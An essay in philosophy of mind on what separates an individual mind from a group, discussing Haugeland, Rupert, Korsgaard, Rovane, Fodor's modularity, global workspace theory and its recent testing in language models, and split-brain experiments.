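The philosopher John Haugeland used Simon's idea to ask where a mind ends. He defined a component of a system as a fairly self-contained part that interacts with other components only through interfaces. *Haugeland on Systems* reports that he defined an interface as a point of contact where the interactions are well defined, reliable and relatively simple. The socket between a lamp and the mains is an example.

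In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher explain the idea with a university. A philosophy department can have offices all over the campus and still be one component, because its members are constantly in touch. When they choose a new colleague, they debate the choice in a meeting and then send the dean a short report. The meeting is a high-bandwidth interaction within a component, since a lot of information passes between the members, while the report is a low-bandwidth interaction between components.

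Haugeland concluded that the skin is not an important boundary for the mind. In passages that *from Having Thought* (2008) reproduces from his book, he argues that the nerves to the fingers carry signals too rich and too loosely structured to count as an interface, so mind and hand form a single unit, though he made no such claim for the liver. He thought a road could also belong to the system that finds the way. He got from Berkeley to San Jose by picking the right road and staying on it until the end. The road did the job that a memorised route would otherwise have done, so he saw no reason to count the route as part of the system and exclude the road.

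This gives us a reason to count two colleagues as two minds. They can exchange only what they can put into words, looks and gestures, so each has to compress a thought into a sentence that the other then interprets. A sentence is a good example of an interface. Nothing so narrow seems to separate what a person sees from how her hand moves towards a cup. (In AI systems, where engineers decide how wide the channels are, researchers can measure the difference.)

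High bandwidth isn't enough for a mind, however. Adams and Maher imagine Nat bungee jumping. We can't explain how his body moves without the cord, or how the cord moves without his body, yet none of his thinking goes on in the cord. They therefore add a condition from Haugeland's other work that has nothing to do with bandwidth. The system as a whole has to take responsibility for what its states mean, which involves criticising itself. Haugeland also held that which interactions matter "depends fundamentally on what we're interested in". To understand an ant's path over a beach, we may have to treat the ant and the beach as one unit, but a biologist studying the ant's digestion can ignore the beach. Similarly, a hiring committee might be one unit when we explain whom it hired, and eight people when we explain who was angry afterwards.

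### Parts that work together

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, argues that flexibility is central to intelligence. He thinks a person can hold a conversation, do sums and find her way home because many mechanisms can combine in different ways. His criterion for a cognitive system picks out the mechanisms that can combine like this, and it doesn't require them to interact with one another.

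We start with all the mechanisms that have contributed to someone's intelligent behaviour. For each kind of behaviour and each set of mechanisms, we work out the probability that some members of the set contribute, given that the rest do. We then rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones. Finally, we count how often each mechanism appears above the gap. If Rupert is right, these counts will also have a gap, and the mechanisms above it make up the cognitive system.

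Suppose a woman has avoided an obstacle on 100 occasions. A mechanism for controlling movement contributed every time, and one for detecting edges contributed 90 times, since on the other ten she was crossing her bedroom in the dark. The probability of movement control given edge detection is then 1, and the probability of edge detection given movement control is 0.9. On 3 of the 90 occasions she used a torch. The probability of edge detection given the torch is 1, but the probability of the torch given edge detection is about 0.03. The torch also contributes nothing when she talks or does sums, so it ranks far below the two mechanisms in the final count. With four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour, Rupert's list of such probabilities has 50 entries. He allows that a phone that contributes to many kinds of behaviour could fall inside the boundary.

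The philosopher Andy Clark objected that a mind made of isolated modules wouldn't count as one system. Rupert replied that mechanisms can contribute together without affecting each other. For example, seeing and parsing speech may occur together because we look at the people we are listening to. This answers Clark, but Rupert and Haugeland are then measuring different things. By Rupert's standard, parts that never exchange anything can belong to one mind, just as two people can regularly give to the same charity without having met.

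They may also disagree about groups. Edwin Hutchins, who studied the navigation team that Huebner uses as an example, put the boundary of a cognitive system where interaction becomes much less dense. He concluded that a ship's crew, with many of its instruments, is sometimes one system. The crew scores much lower by Rupert's count. The sailor at the telescope and the plotter contribute together when the ship is near land and hardly ever otherwise. The plotter's eyes, memory and hands, however, contribute together when he navigates, plays cards and writes home. Rupert adds that his method is unreliable for a subject with a narrow range of behaviour, and a team that only fixes positions has a very narrow one.

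Integration is probably the best structural reason for thinking that a person differs from a team. Its weakness is that we have to decide at the start whose behaviour to collect. This is easy with people, because each has a body, but with a lead agent and the agents it instructs, it is the question in dispute. If we collect the behaviour of the whole research system, its members look like parts of one mind because they contribute together on almost every task, but if we collect each agent's behaviour separately, we will find several minds.

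### One life to lead

The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared a person to a nation. A nation is just its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory, and he thought a person was just a brain, a body and a series of connected events. Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, is willing to grant that there is nothing deeper in a person, but she argues that a person still has to be one agent for practical reasons.

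A person has conflicting motives but only one body to act with. If half of her sends the legs left and the other half sends them right, she gets nowhere, so the halves have to agree somehow. To make up her mind, she also has to look for reasons, because even if the strongest desire always wins, she can't decide by waiting to see which one does. When she looks for reasons, she treats herself as something over and above her desires that chooses among them. Her choices also reach into the future, since careers and friendships take years. Korsgaard thus reverses the usual explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

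Korsgaard accepts that groups can be agents, and writes of "agents of different sizes". She compares a person to a state rather than a nation, because a state exists only where citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts, making decisions and planning ahead. According to Fourie, the philosopher Peter French similarly thought that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. For Korsgaard, a person differs from a group in how badly she needs unity. People who share a territory need a state, but psychological functions that share a body need even more urgently to become one person, because they cannot leave, whereas citizens can emigrate.

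Minsky also traced the idea of a single self to our having one body, though he regarded that self as a useful fiction. Korsgaard thinks the unity is real because we bring it about. One might object that needing unity doesn't guarantee having it, since people in a civil war need a unified state but lack one. But a body that does one thing at a time forces some settlement at every moment, whereas a territory can remain divided for decades.

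Korsgaard's argument applies to the human body only as long as the body is the unit of action. She discusses Thomas Nagel's story of a society that replaces each person over thirty with a new copy every year, and says that such a series of copies would be one person, since it could carry out plans and keep up friendships. She would presumably not mind if a conversation with an AI model moved from a processor in New York to one in Texas. But the seventeen copies of the household assistant can pursue seventeen tasks at once, and perhaps only the need to give the owner one reply makes them settle on anything.

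### Agents larger and smaller than a human being

In *Group Agency and Individualism* (2014), Carol Rovane goes further than Korsgaard and doesn't appeal to the body. She thinks an agent exists wherever deliberation from a point of view aims at overall rational unity. Someone with that aim tries to resolve contradictions among her beliefs, rank her goals and act on the results. Human beings usually do this over a whole life, but nothing in their nature requires it. Rovane holds that such unity is always a product of "effort and will", and that there are no natural persons.

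One human being could therefore contain several agents. *Why do individuals matter?* (Rovane, 2006) mentions Jekyll and Hyde, and also real people with dissociative disorders, who may have more than one centre of unity. Several human beings could also be one agent. Suppose a woman on a hospital's board votes to close a ward because the hospital can't afford it, although she would much rather keep it open. On Rovane's account, her thoughts about the budget belong to the hospital's point of view and her private wish belongs to another, which covers only part of her life. So joining a group agent tends to divide a person into more than one point of view.

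This is hard to accept as a general claim about membership. The woman may lie awake over the vote, wonder whether she can go on serving the hospital, and resign. If she tries to reconcile her duty to the hospital with what she thinks right, she is trying to unify both sets of thoughts, which Rovane takes to be the mark of a single point of view. List and Pettit's view that members of a group agent remain whole persons fits her better. Rovane's account seems more plausible for someone who keeps work and home so far apart that she never notices when they conflict.

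### Three judges

Aiming at consistency is harder for a group than for a person. Suppose three judges must decide whether a will is valid. Let *p* be the claim that enough witnesses were present and *q* the claim that the dead man was of sound mind. The will is valid if and only if both are true.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
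| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

As in the earlier case about breach of contract, each judge is consistent but the majority findings contradict one another. List and Pettit call this pattern the discursive dilemma.

Changing the number of votes required doesn't help. Suppose the court applies one rule to every claim and to the denial of every claim, and the rule depends only on how many judges agree. The court must accept either a claim or its denial, but not both, so the rule has to give opposite results for two votes and for one. If two votes are enough, the court reaches the contradiction in the table. If two aren't enough, then one must be, and the court denies *p*, denies *q* and accepts that both are true. A rule that requires unanimity avoids the contradiction, but only by leaving the court with no view on any of the three claims. Rovane reports that List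 has proved several further formal results about other ways of combining members' views.

The court's answer to one question therefore has to depend on its answers to the others. It might follow the majority on the two questions that come up first and infer the answer to the third. If it votes first on *p* and *q*, it must conclude that the will is valid. If it votes first on *p* and the will's validity, it must conclude that the man wasn't of sound mind, though two of the three judges think he was. If it votes first on *q* and validity, it must conclude that there weren't enough witnesses. All three sets of findings are consistent, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which one the court reaches.

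If the court is only an aggregate, its findings don't have to be consistent, because the table is a good summary of what three people think. But an agent acts on its goals and information taken together. Nobody could predict from the three majority findings whether the court would hand over the estate, and either decision would contradict one of them.

Goals can become inconsistent in the same way, as Kenneth Arrow showed for votes on preferences. If three directors rank three factory sites ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever site they choose, two of the three will prefer the same alternative.

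List and Pettit therefore require more of a group agent than representations, goals and the capacity to act on them. It must also form its attitudes in a way that keeps them rational as a whole, so it must sometimes overrule what most of its members think about a particular question. This is also why List and Pettit regard its attitudes as its own. Their moral requirement is that the group shouldn't dominate its members and should protect their rights and interests. They think simple majority rule meets neither the rational nor the moral requirement.

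Rovane thinks a group is an agent only so far as its members reason from a common point of view, and that repairing the votes therefore isn't enough. People often vote the same way for different reasons. Judges A and B both believe there were enough witnesses, but if A trusts the solicitor and B trusts the signatures, they may well disagree in the next case. A procedure can make the court's findings consistent without giving it any common considerations to reason from. Rovane's standard is demanding. A court of three could meet it by talking the case through, but a national electorate hardly could, and she doesn't offer it as a realistic model of how any very large group decides.

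By either standard, the assistant that puts a question to three models does not count as an individual just because a fourth model merges their answers. The merged answer may be consistent, but if the system carries nothing over to the next question, it has no standing attitudes to revise.

### A line or a scale

Neither approach gives a sharp line between an individual and a group. Interaction varies by degrees, and so does the need to act together. Requiring full consistency would give a sharp line, because a set of beliefs either contains a contradiction or doesn't, but it would exclude every human being. Rovane instead looks for a commitment to removing contradictions, and she allows that people in any joint endeavour achieve "in degree" the unity of an individual person.

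Integration comes in degrees, but the scale can still have large gaps. Simon could divide a substance into molecules because its bonds were either strong or weak, and Rupert expects a similar gap between the mechanisms of a mind and everything else. Such a gap would provide a principled threshold. He admits that there might be several gaps, in which case a person could consist of several systems, one inside another. The gap between people and the groups we know looks wide, since brain areas exchange far more information than colleagues do. It may not stay wide for machines, because an engineer can connect two AI systems as closely or as loosely as she likes.

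The structural and practical tests can also give opposite results. Ainslie's party-goer has one closely connected brain, but she plans an early night and then goes out. Judges who live in different cities and exchange a few pages a month are very loosely connected, yet their court may follow its precedents for a century. By Haugeland's measure, she is one unit and the judges are several, but the court keeps to a single point of view better than she does. Split-brain patients are a harder case, because surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of their brains, yet they behave in daily life much like anyone else.

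The right test depends partly on what we want to know. An engineer who wants to repair a system needs to know which parts exchange what, and Simon's method will help her. Someone who wants to make a contract with the system needs to know whether it will keep its commitments. For a human being, both tests usually pick out a single body. But an AI model that runs in many separate conversations may be tightly integrated within each one and still have no way to keep a promise it made in another.

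## Is central thought modular?

Simon and Haugeland distinguish individuals from groups by how much their parts exchange with one another. In a person, the exchange that matters most may be among beliefs. When a woman is about to buy a house, her knowledge of the local river, a remark by her plumber, or a memory of how her aunt coped with stairs could change her mind. If any of her beliefs can affect any of her decisions, her mind has a common centre. A firm lacks one because its employees never share most of what they know. But if her beliefs are held in separate systems that pass one another only a few results, she is more like a federation whose states send each other reports.

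Fodor thought that modules handle perception and language, but that central cognition, which uses their output to form beliefs and plans, isn't modular. Defenders of massive modularity think central cognition is modular too.

### Fodor's marks of a module

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor listed nine features that modules share, at least to some interesting extent. A module handles one kind of input, such as speech. It works quickly and involuntarily, so we can't hear a sentence in our own language as mere noise. The rest of the mind receives its output but not the steps that produced it, and that output is fairly basic ("dog" rather than "the dog that bit the postman"). A module has its own brain circuits, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops in children at its own pace and in its own order. The ninth feature, which Fodor considered the most important, is encapsulation,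 which means that a module can't use what the person knows beyond the information in the module itself.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the usual example. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that spread outwards, and the line with fins looks longer. Someone can measure both, be certain that they are equal, and still see one as longer. If her visual system could draw on everything she believes, the illusion would disappear once she had measured the lines. Fodor thought this insulation was useful because it saves time and because an animal needs to see what is there even when it has good reason to expect something else.

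### Why Fodor thought belief was different

Fodor modeled how people arrive at beliefs on science, and he thought scientific reasoning had two features that no encapsulated system could have. The first is that it is isotropic, meaning that any established fact may turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis. Fodor remarked that botany might in principle constrain astronomy. Similarly, in the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the physics of heat to calculate that the Sun had probably not shone for more than 100 million years. This counted against Darwin's theory of evolution, which seemed to need far longer.

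The second feature is that it is Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well the evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on the whole system of beliefs, for example on how simple the system would be with the hypothesis added. The same hypothesis could simplify one person's beliefs and complicate another's. A man who finds his back door open may suspect a burglar or his own forgetfulness. Either would explain the door, but which he should believe depends on how much else he would have to revise, and he can't find that out by examining the two hypotheses alone.

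Fodor concluded that computational psychology could not yet explain central cognition. A computer, as he understood it, works by local steps, each of which depends only on the form of the symbols it is processing, but simplicity isn't a local property. Checking all the beliefs together would take far too long, because *n* independent claims can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 claims, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

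The computer could consider only the relevant beliefs, but it would need a way to identify them. Fodor illustrated this difficulty in 1987 with the "fridgeon", which he defined as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. By switching on the fridge, he turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. A mind that updated its beliefs about all of them would never finish, so it has to ignore them. To make a machine do the same, a programmer needs a general rule for which consequences to ignore. AI researchers call this a form of the frame problem.

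Fodor summed up his pessimism in a "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science": the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. Perhaps for this reason, much of the research after his book was about modules, as Murphy (2019) observes in *On Fodor's First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science*.

Fodor's comparison of individual thought with science is weaker than he needed. Scientists took decades to reconcile physics with the age of life on Earth, and thousands of people contributed. An individual often fails to connect two things she knows well, as when she checks for post on a Sunday. It is more plausible that any of her beliefs could affect any other, given time and a reminder, than that all of them affect every judgment she makes. It is also odd that Fodor models the unity of an individual mind on something a community does.

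### The case for massive modularity

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby drew the opposite conclusion from the same explosion of possibilities. An animal that can do any of 100 things each minute has 100² = 10,000 possible courses of action after two minutes and 100⁶⁰ = 10¹²⁰ after an hour. They argued that no general-purpose learner could find the few that lead to survival. What counts as success also differs between problems, such as choosing a mate and choosing food. They concluded that natural selection should have produced many mechanisms with built-in assumptions about particular problems, and they compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife.

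This shows that people need a lot of built-in guidance, but not that they need separate mechanisms. The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out in 1998 that one general mechanism could be enough if it had an innate library of specialised knowledge, much like the little man with his shoelace manual in Fodor's story.

Anyone who thinks that central cognition consists of modules must explain how people combine what they know about different things. Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, proposed that some modules take the outputs of other modules as their input. A module for recognising cats could receive a shape from vision and a miaow from hearing. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2002), he added that modules compete for the brain's limited energy. Many modules could respond to a given situation, and the context affects which of them get the energy to do so. A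 person can then behave flexibly although each module is rigid, and no part of her needs to survey everything she knows.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers's *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006) is the most thorough defence of the view that central thought is modular. One of his arguments extends Herbert Simon's point that complex things evolve more easily from stable parts. Another is that mental processes have to be tractable, so each can draw on only a little of what the person believes.

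Carruthers noticed that a process can meet this second requirement in two ways. It may be permanently cut off from most beliefs, as vision seems to be, or it may be able to reach any belief but use only a few each time. For example, someone who wants to know which of two German cities is larger might ask whether either is the capital, then whether either has a leading football team, and stop as soon as an answer favours one city. This procedure could draw on any fact, but it never uses many. Carruthers counts both kinds of process as encapsulated and calls the second "wide-scope" encapsulation.

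This makes massive modularity much easier to believe, and much closer to Fodor's view. If a process can reach any belief, it is isotropic in Fodor's sense. Carruthers then denies only that people weigh their beliefs as a whole, and a mind of that kind would still have access to all its beliefs, which a federation lacks.

### Cards and cheaters

The best-known evidence for a module in central cognition comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards you must turn over to test the rule "If a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other." The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with some other number would break the rule. Most people choose D alone or D and 3. According to Cosmides and Tooby, only 5 to 30 percent of people get such problems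 right.

Now suppose the cards stand for four people in a bar, with each person's drink on one side and age on the other. The visible sides read "beer", "cola", "22" and "16", and nobody under 19 may drink beer. Most people see at once that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. When Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a problem like this in 1982, about three quarters solved it.

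Familiarity could explain this result, so Cosmides (1989) used unfamiliar rules. In one story, men on an imaginary island may eat cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, only if they have a tattoo showing they are married. About three quarters of her participants chose the right cards, compared with about a fifth when the same rule only described who ate what. She also reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logic then required checking the man with a tattoo and the man who wasn't eating cassava, but most participants still checked the eater and the man without a tattoo, apparently because they were looking for cheats. Cosmides concluded that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting those who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it.

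Fodor objected in 2000 that the two kinds of problem differ in more than their subject. The letter rule is a claim that participants have to test, whereas the beer rule tells people what to do, and participants have to find whoever disobeys it. On this reading, the second task is easier, and explaining why requires no special mechanism. Sperber himself, with Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto, argued in 1995 that people choose whichever cards seem relevant given what they take the rule to mean. Many participants solved the problem when the rule was "If a woman has a child, she has had sex", which involves no cheating, because it brings to mind a mother who is a virgin.

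Cosmides and Tooby answer the first objection with evidence from a brain-injured patient known as R.M. He solved 70 percent of problems about safety rules, such as wearing gloves for dangerous work, but only 39 percent of those about social exchange. Since both kinds of rule tell people what to do, Fodor's distinction can't account for the gap. R.M.'s results are the strongest evidence for a separate mechanism, but they come from one man with damage to several regions of his brain. Even if he had lost a cheater detector, that would show only that central cognition contains one module, not that it consists mostly of modules.

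### What is left of the word

Massive modularists have usually defended their thesis with a weaker definition of a module than Fodor's, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that even perception doesn't meet Fodor's standard. A single flash often looks like two if two beeps accompany it, and someone who hears "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" may hear "da". Vision and hearing evidently use each other's information. Fodor's defenders can reply that a beep is sensory input rather than a belief, and that knowing about the illusion doesn't make the second flash disappear. But if vision and hearing share this much, it is hard to see them as isolated systems.

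The marks of modularity also don't always occur together. Skilled reading is fast, hard to suppress and reliant on a particular patch of the visual brain, but writing is only a few thousand years old, and children need years of lessons to learn to read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* notes that evolutionary psychologists use a less stringent idea of modularity. On the loosest version, a module is any mechanism with its own job, and hardly anyone denies that the mind has many of those. Huebner's argument for group minds depends on modules of roughly this loose kind. In Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers to talk about specialisation.

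Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the whole debate rests on a confusion of levels. If we describe a person as someone who believes and decides, a module is something that happens in her without her control, as the illusion does. If we describe the mechanisms that make her work, they also do her deciding, so there is no "her" apart from them. Fodor's opponents were describing mechanisms, but his supporters took them to be claiming that the whole person consists of reflexes. The mistake resembles keeping Minsky's watching Self in a theory that was supposed to replace it.

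This explains much of the debate, but not all of it. *Making sense of the modularity debate* (Egeland, 2024) describes the main disagreement as being over whether all or most of our cognitive mechanisms are modular. Even without the word "modular", we can ask for any two mechanisms whether one can use information that the other holds, and that question has an answer whichever level we started from.

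### Specialists and generalists in the brain

In 2011, Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher tested whether the brain's language areas are specialised for language. Earlier brain scans had seemed to show that these areas also help with arithmetic and music. But the areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many people's scans can blur neighbouring areas together. Fedorenko and her colleagues therefore first located each participant's own language areas by finding where the brain responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They then scanned the same people doing arithmetic, holding items in memory, resisting distractions and listening to music. The language areas responded little or not at all.

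Evidence from brain damage supports the same conclusion. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men whose strokes had severely impaired their grammar. The men could still do calculations in which the order of the numbers matters and solve problems containing brackets. People can evidently calculate without much of what lets them understand sentences.

Other areas are used in many kinds of task. In 2013 Fedorenko, Kanwisher and John Duncan compared brain activity during easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading words. The same small regions at the front and top of the brain, often right beside specialised areas, were more active during the hard versions. Duncan calls these regions the multiple-demand system. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and others studied 80 patients with brain injuries. The more of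 the multiple-demand system patients had lost, the worse they did on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language areas had no comparable effect.

The human brain therefore has both specialized regions and what looks like a shared resource. But a region that is active in seven tasks may serve each one separately, without combining what the person knows about seven subjects.

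Much finer measurements are possible in mice. In 2025, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, published a map of brain activity during decisions. In 12 laboratories, 139 mice learned the same task. A striped patch, sometimes too faint to see, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre for a sip of sugar water. For long stretches, the patch appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, so a mouse that remembered recent trials could guess well when it saw nothing. The researchers inserted probes 699 times and recorded from about 620,000 neurons in 279 brain areas.

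Signals about the patch appeared briefly in visual areas, then spread to regions that also carried signals about the mouse's choice. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere. A companion study found that a fifth to a third of the regions, including early stages of the visual system, carried traces of the mouse's expectation about which side was more likely.

The result for early vision is evidence against strict encapsulation, since the mouse's expectations seem to affect processing that Fodor would have sealed off. The other results are harder to interpret, because finding a signal in a region doesn't show that the region uses it, and the mice were tested on only one, heavily practised task. The map makes it unlikely that a mouse decides in one place, but Fodor's argument never required the common centre to be a single place in the brain.

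### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, partly supports each side. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who later developed a neuronal version with Jean-Pierre Changeux, describe the theory in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently. At any moment, a few pieces of information win a competition to enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the processors. It holds that being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace.

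A thought in the workspace can affect speech, memory and planning at once, which explains how a remark about a river can influence a decision about a house. But the workspace has very limited capacity. Dehaene and colleagues cite the experiment in which people who are busy with one task fail to notice someone dressed as a gorilla. They also cite recordings of what they call ignition, in which a stimulus just strong enough to notice sets off a sudden, widespread and lasting burst of brain activity after about a quarter of a second. The activity from a slightly weaker stimulus dies out in the specialised areas. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't.

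Murray Shanahan and Baars argued in 2005 that this arrangement also eases the frame problem. No central process has to search all of the person's beliefs for the relevant ones, because the workspace broadcasts the current thought and each specialist checks in parallel whether it has something to contribute. This would make thinking isotropic, though only about one topic at a time, but not Quinean, because nothing weighs the whole system of beliefs. Each specialist must also still recognise when it is relevant, much as Minsky and Singh's critics had to identify what sort of trouble the system was in.

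The evidence for the workspace theory is mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate consortium published a test that supporters of the workspace theory and of Tononi's integrated information theory had designed together. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters. The workspace theory predicted a second burst of activity in the front of the brain when a picture disappeared, and the researchers mostly didn't find one. The front of the brain also carried less information about some features of the pictures than the theory implied. Integrated information theory failed on a different prediction. These results don't refute the more modest claim that some information is widely available in the brain and most isn't.

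### A workspace in a language model

Researchers can test that claim directly in language models, because they can change what a model is representing and see which abilities depend on it. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. All the components of a language model share one hidden state, so the model has a common centre in one sense. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether a small part of that state has a special role.

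They started from the idea that people can usually report what is in their workspace, and looked for whatever a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to the hidden state *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* would alter the final hidden state at that token or a later one, *t*′. They averaged this effect over token positions and a thousand varied texts:

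*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying a hidden state by *J*(ℓ) and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the hidden state makes the model more likely to output at some point, in an average context. Averaging over contexts separates these from tokens that matter only to the current sentence. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, although the model wrote only 49.

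The lens also identifies a direction in the hidden state for each word, so the researchers could swap one concept for another and leave the rest unchanged. When a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers. After the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps in 50 two-step questions produced the correct answer for the new concept 54 percent of the time for the smallest model and 70 percent for the two larger ones.

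Such swaps can test for broadcasting. If one representation of France is available to every process, then replacing it with one of China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent alike, and in that example it did. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so the model's knowledge is not equally available across topics.

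The researchers also found something like encapsulation. They gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. The model then identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The swap did not affect its ability to write the language, just as measuring the Müller-Lyer lines does not stop them from looking unequal. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of the research, compares the division between these tasks to the one between adjusting your posture and planning a shopping trip.

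The researchers then suppressed the ten strongest of these directions at each token, across a band of layers. The model could still classify sentences, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a text. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less if it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps served some of the workspace's function.

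The special part of the hidden state typically involves only about 25 words at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the state's variation. Many of those words relate to the same idea. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in this part at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

### How far the comparison goes

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything that workspace theory describes. They have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of encapsulated modules. Information passes through the model's layers once per token, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and sustain one another. The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, it is unreliable in roughly the first third of the layers, and some of its readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also can't predict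 which tasks will need the workspace.

Anthropic employs the researchers and made the models, so outside checks matter. Neel Nanda leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. In the same set of commentaries, which Anthropic invited, he reports that he reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model Anthropic didn't make. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but has no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model, and concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it doesn't.

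In that collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the evidence for this is strong. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents affect what enters next and shared mechanisms pass everything on. They see signs of this but aren't convinced, because representations useful for arithmetic and for fiction could each be widely available without having much to do with one another. The third adds that the workspace coordinates separate modules. They say a model may have many circuits of varying sophistication but no clear modules. Even the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which sound like modules, aren't isolated from one another's results.

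The second claim matters most for the comparison with a group. Making information widely available to the parts of a system doesn't by itself make them a group, just as a shared noticeboard doesn't turn a building's tenants into a committee. The team's evidence for something closer to a stream is that a few attention heads specialise in passing this kind of content from token to token. When they switched off the top 1 percent of heads, the model's success at reporting a concept they had planted in its hidden state fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't lower it. Butlin and his colleagues accept this as the right sort of evidence, but note that each of those heads might carry only a fragment of the content.

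Fodor would probably have found the models more troubling than the workspace. Attention lets a model compare each token with every earlier one, which makes the text in its context isotropic in a simple way. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that means about 5 billion pairs per attention head in each layer, far fewer than the 2 to the power of 100,000 possible subsets of those tokens. Training, not a programmer, determines which comparisons count. A computer can therefore pick out relevant facts well enough to be useful without anyone stating a general rule of relevance, which Fodor gave little reason to expect.

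His First Law may still hold in a modified form, since engineers can build such a system without understanding how it chooses. Gurnee and colleagues can read and change the contents of the workspace, but they have not identified why some representations enter it and others don't.

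## What split-brain patients show about mental unity

If a person is one individual because the parts of her mind depend heavily on one another, then separating the parts should at some point leave two individuals. Surgeons have come close to testing this while treating severe epilepsy. They cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres joining the brain's left and right hemispheres, so that a seizure on one side can't spread to the other. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* dates the first operations to the early 1940s. After recovering, patients move and talk as before, their IQ is unchanged, and they notice nothing odd about how the world looks.

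*The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* cites a 1954 count of 170 to 190 million fibres in the corpus callosum, and recent accounts give 200 or 250 million. Cutting the corpus callosum doesn't separate the hemispheres completely. Some surgeons also cut the smaller bridges between them and others didn't, but in every patient the deeper structures that serve both sides of the brain stayed in place.

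### The classic experiments

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry of Caltech and his student Michael Gazzaniga found out what the operation had changed. Whatever a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes first to her right hemisphere, which also controls her left hand. What she sees to the right goes first to the left hemisphere, which controls her right hand and, in most people, is the only one that produces speech. An experimenter can therefore show something to one hemisphere and ask the other for an answer.

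*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about what the results mean, describes the typical outcome. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen, and the experimenter flashes a picture to the left of it, too briefly for her to turn her eyes. When asked what she saw, she says there was nothing. She then feels several objects with her left hand and picks out the one in the picture. When the picture appears on the right, she names it. A well-known patient called Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but couldn't say why he drew it.

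The hemispheres also fail to combine what each receives. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He says "dog" and draws a fire with his left hand, but never reports a hot dog.

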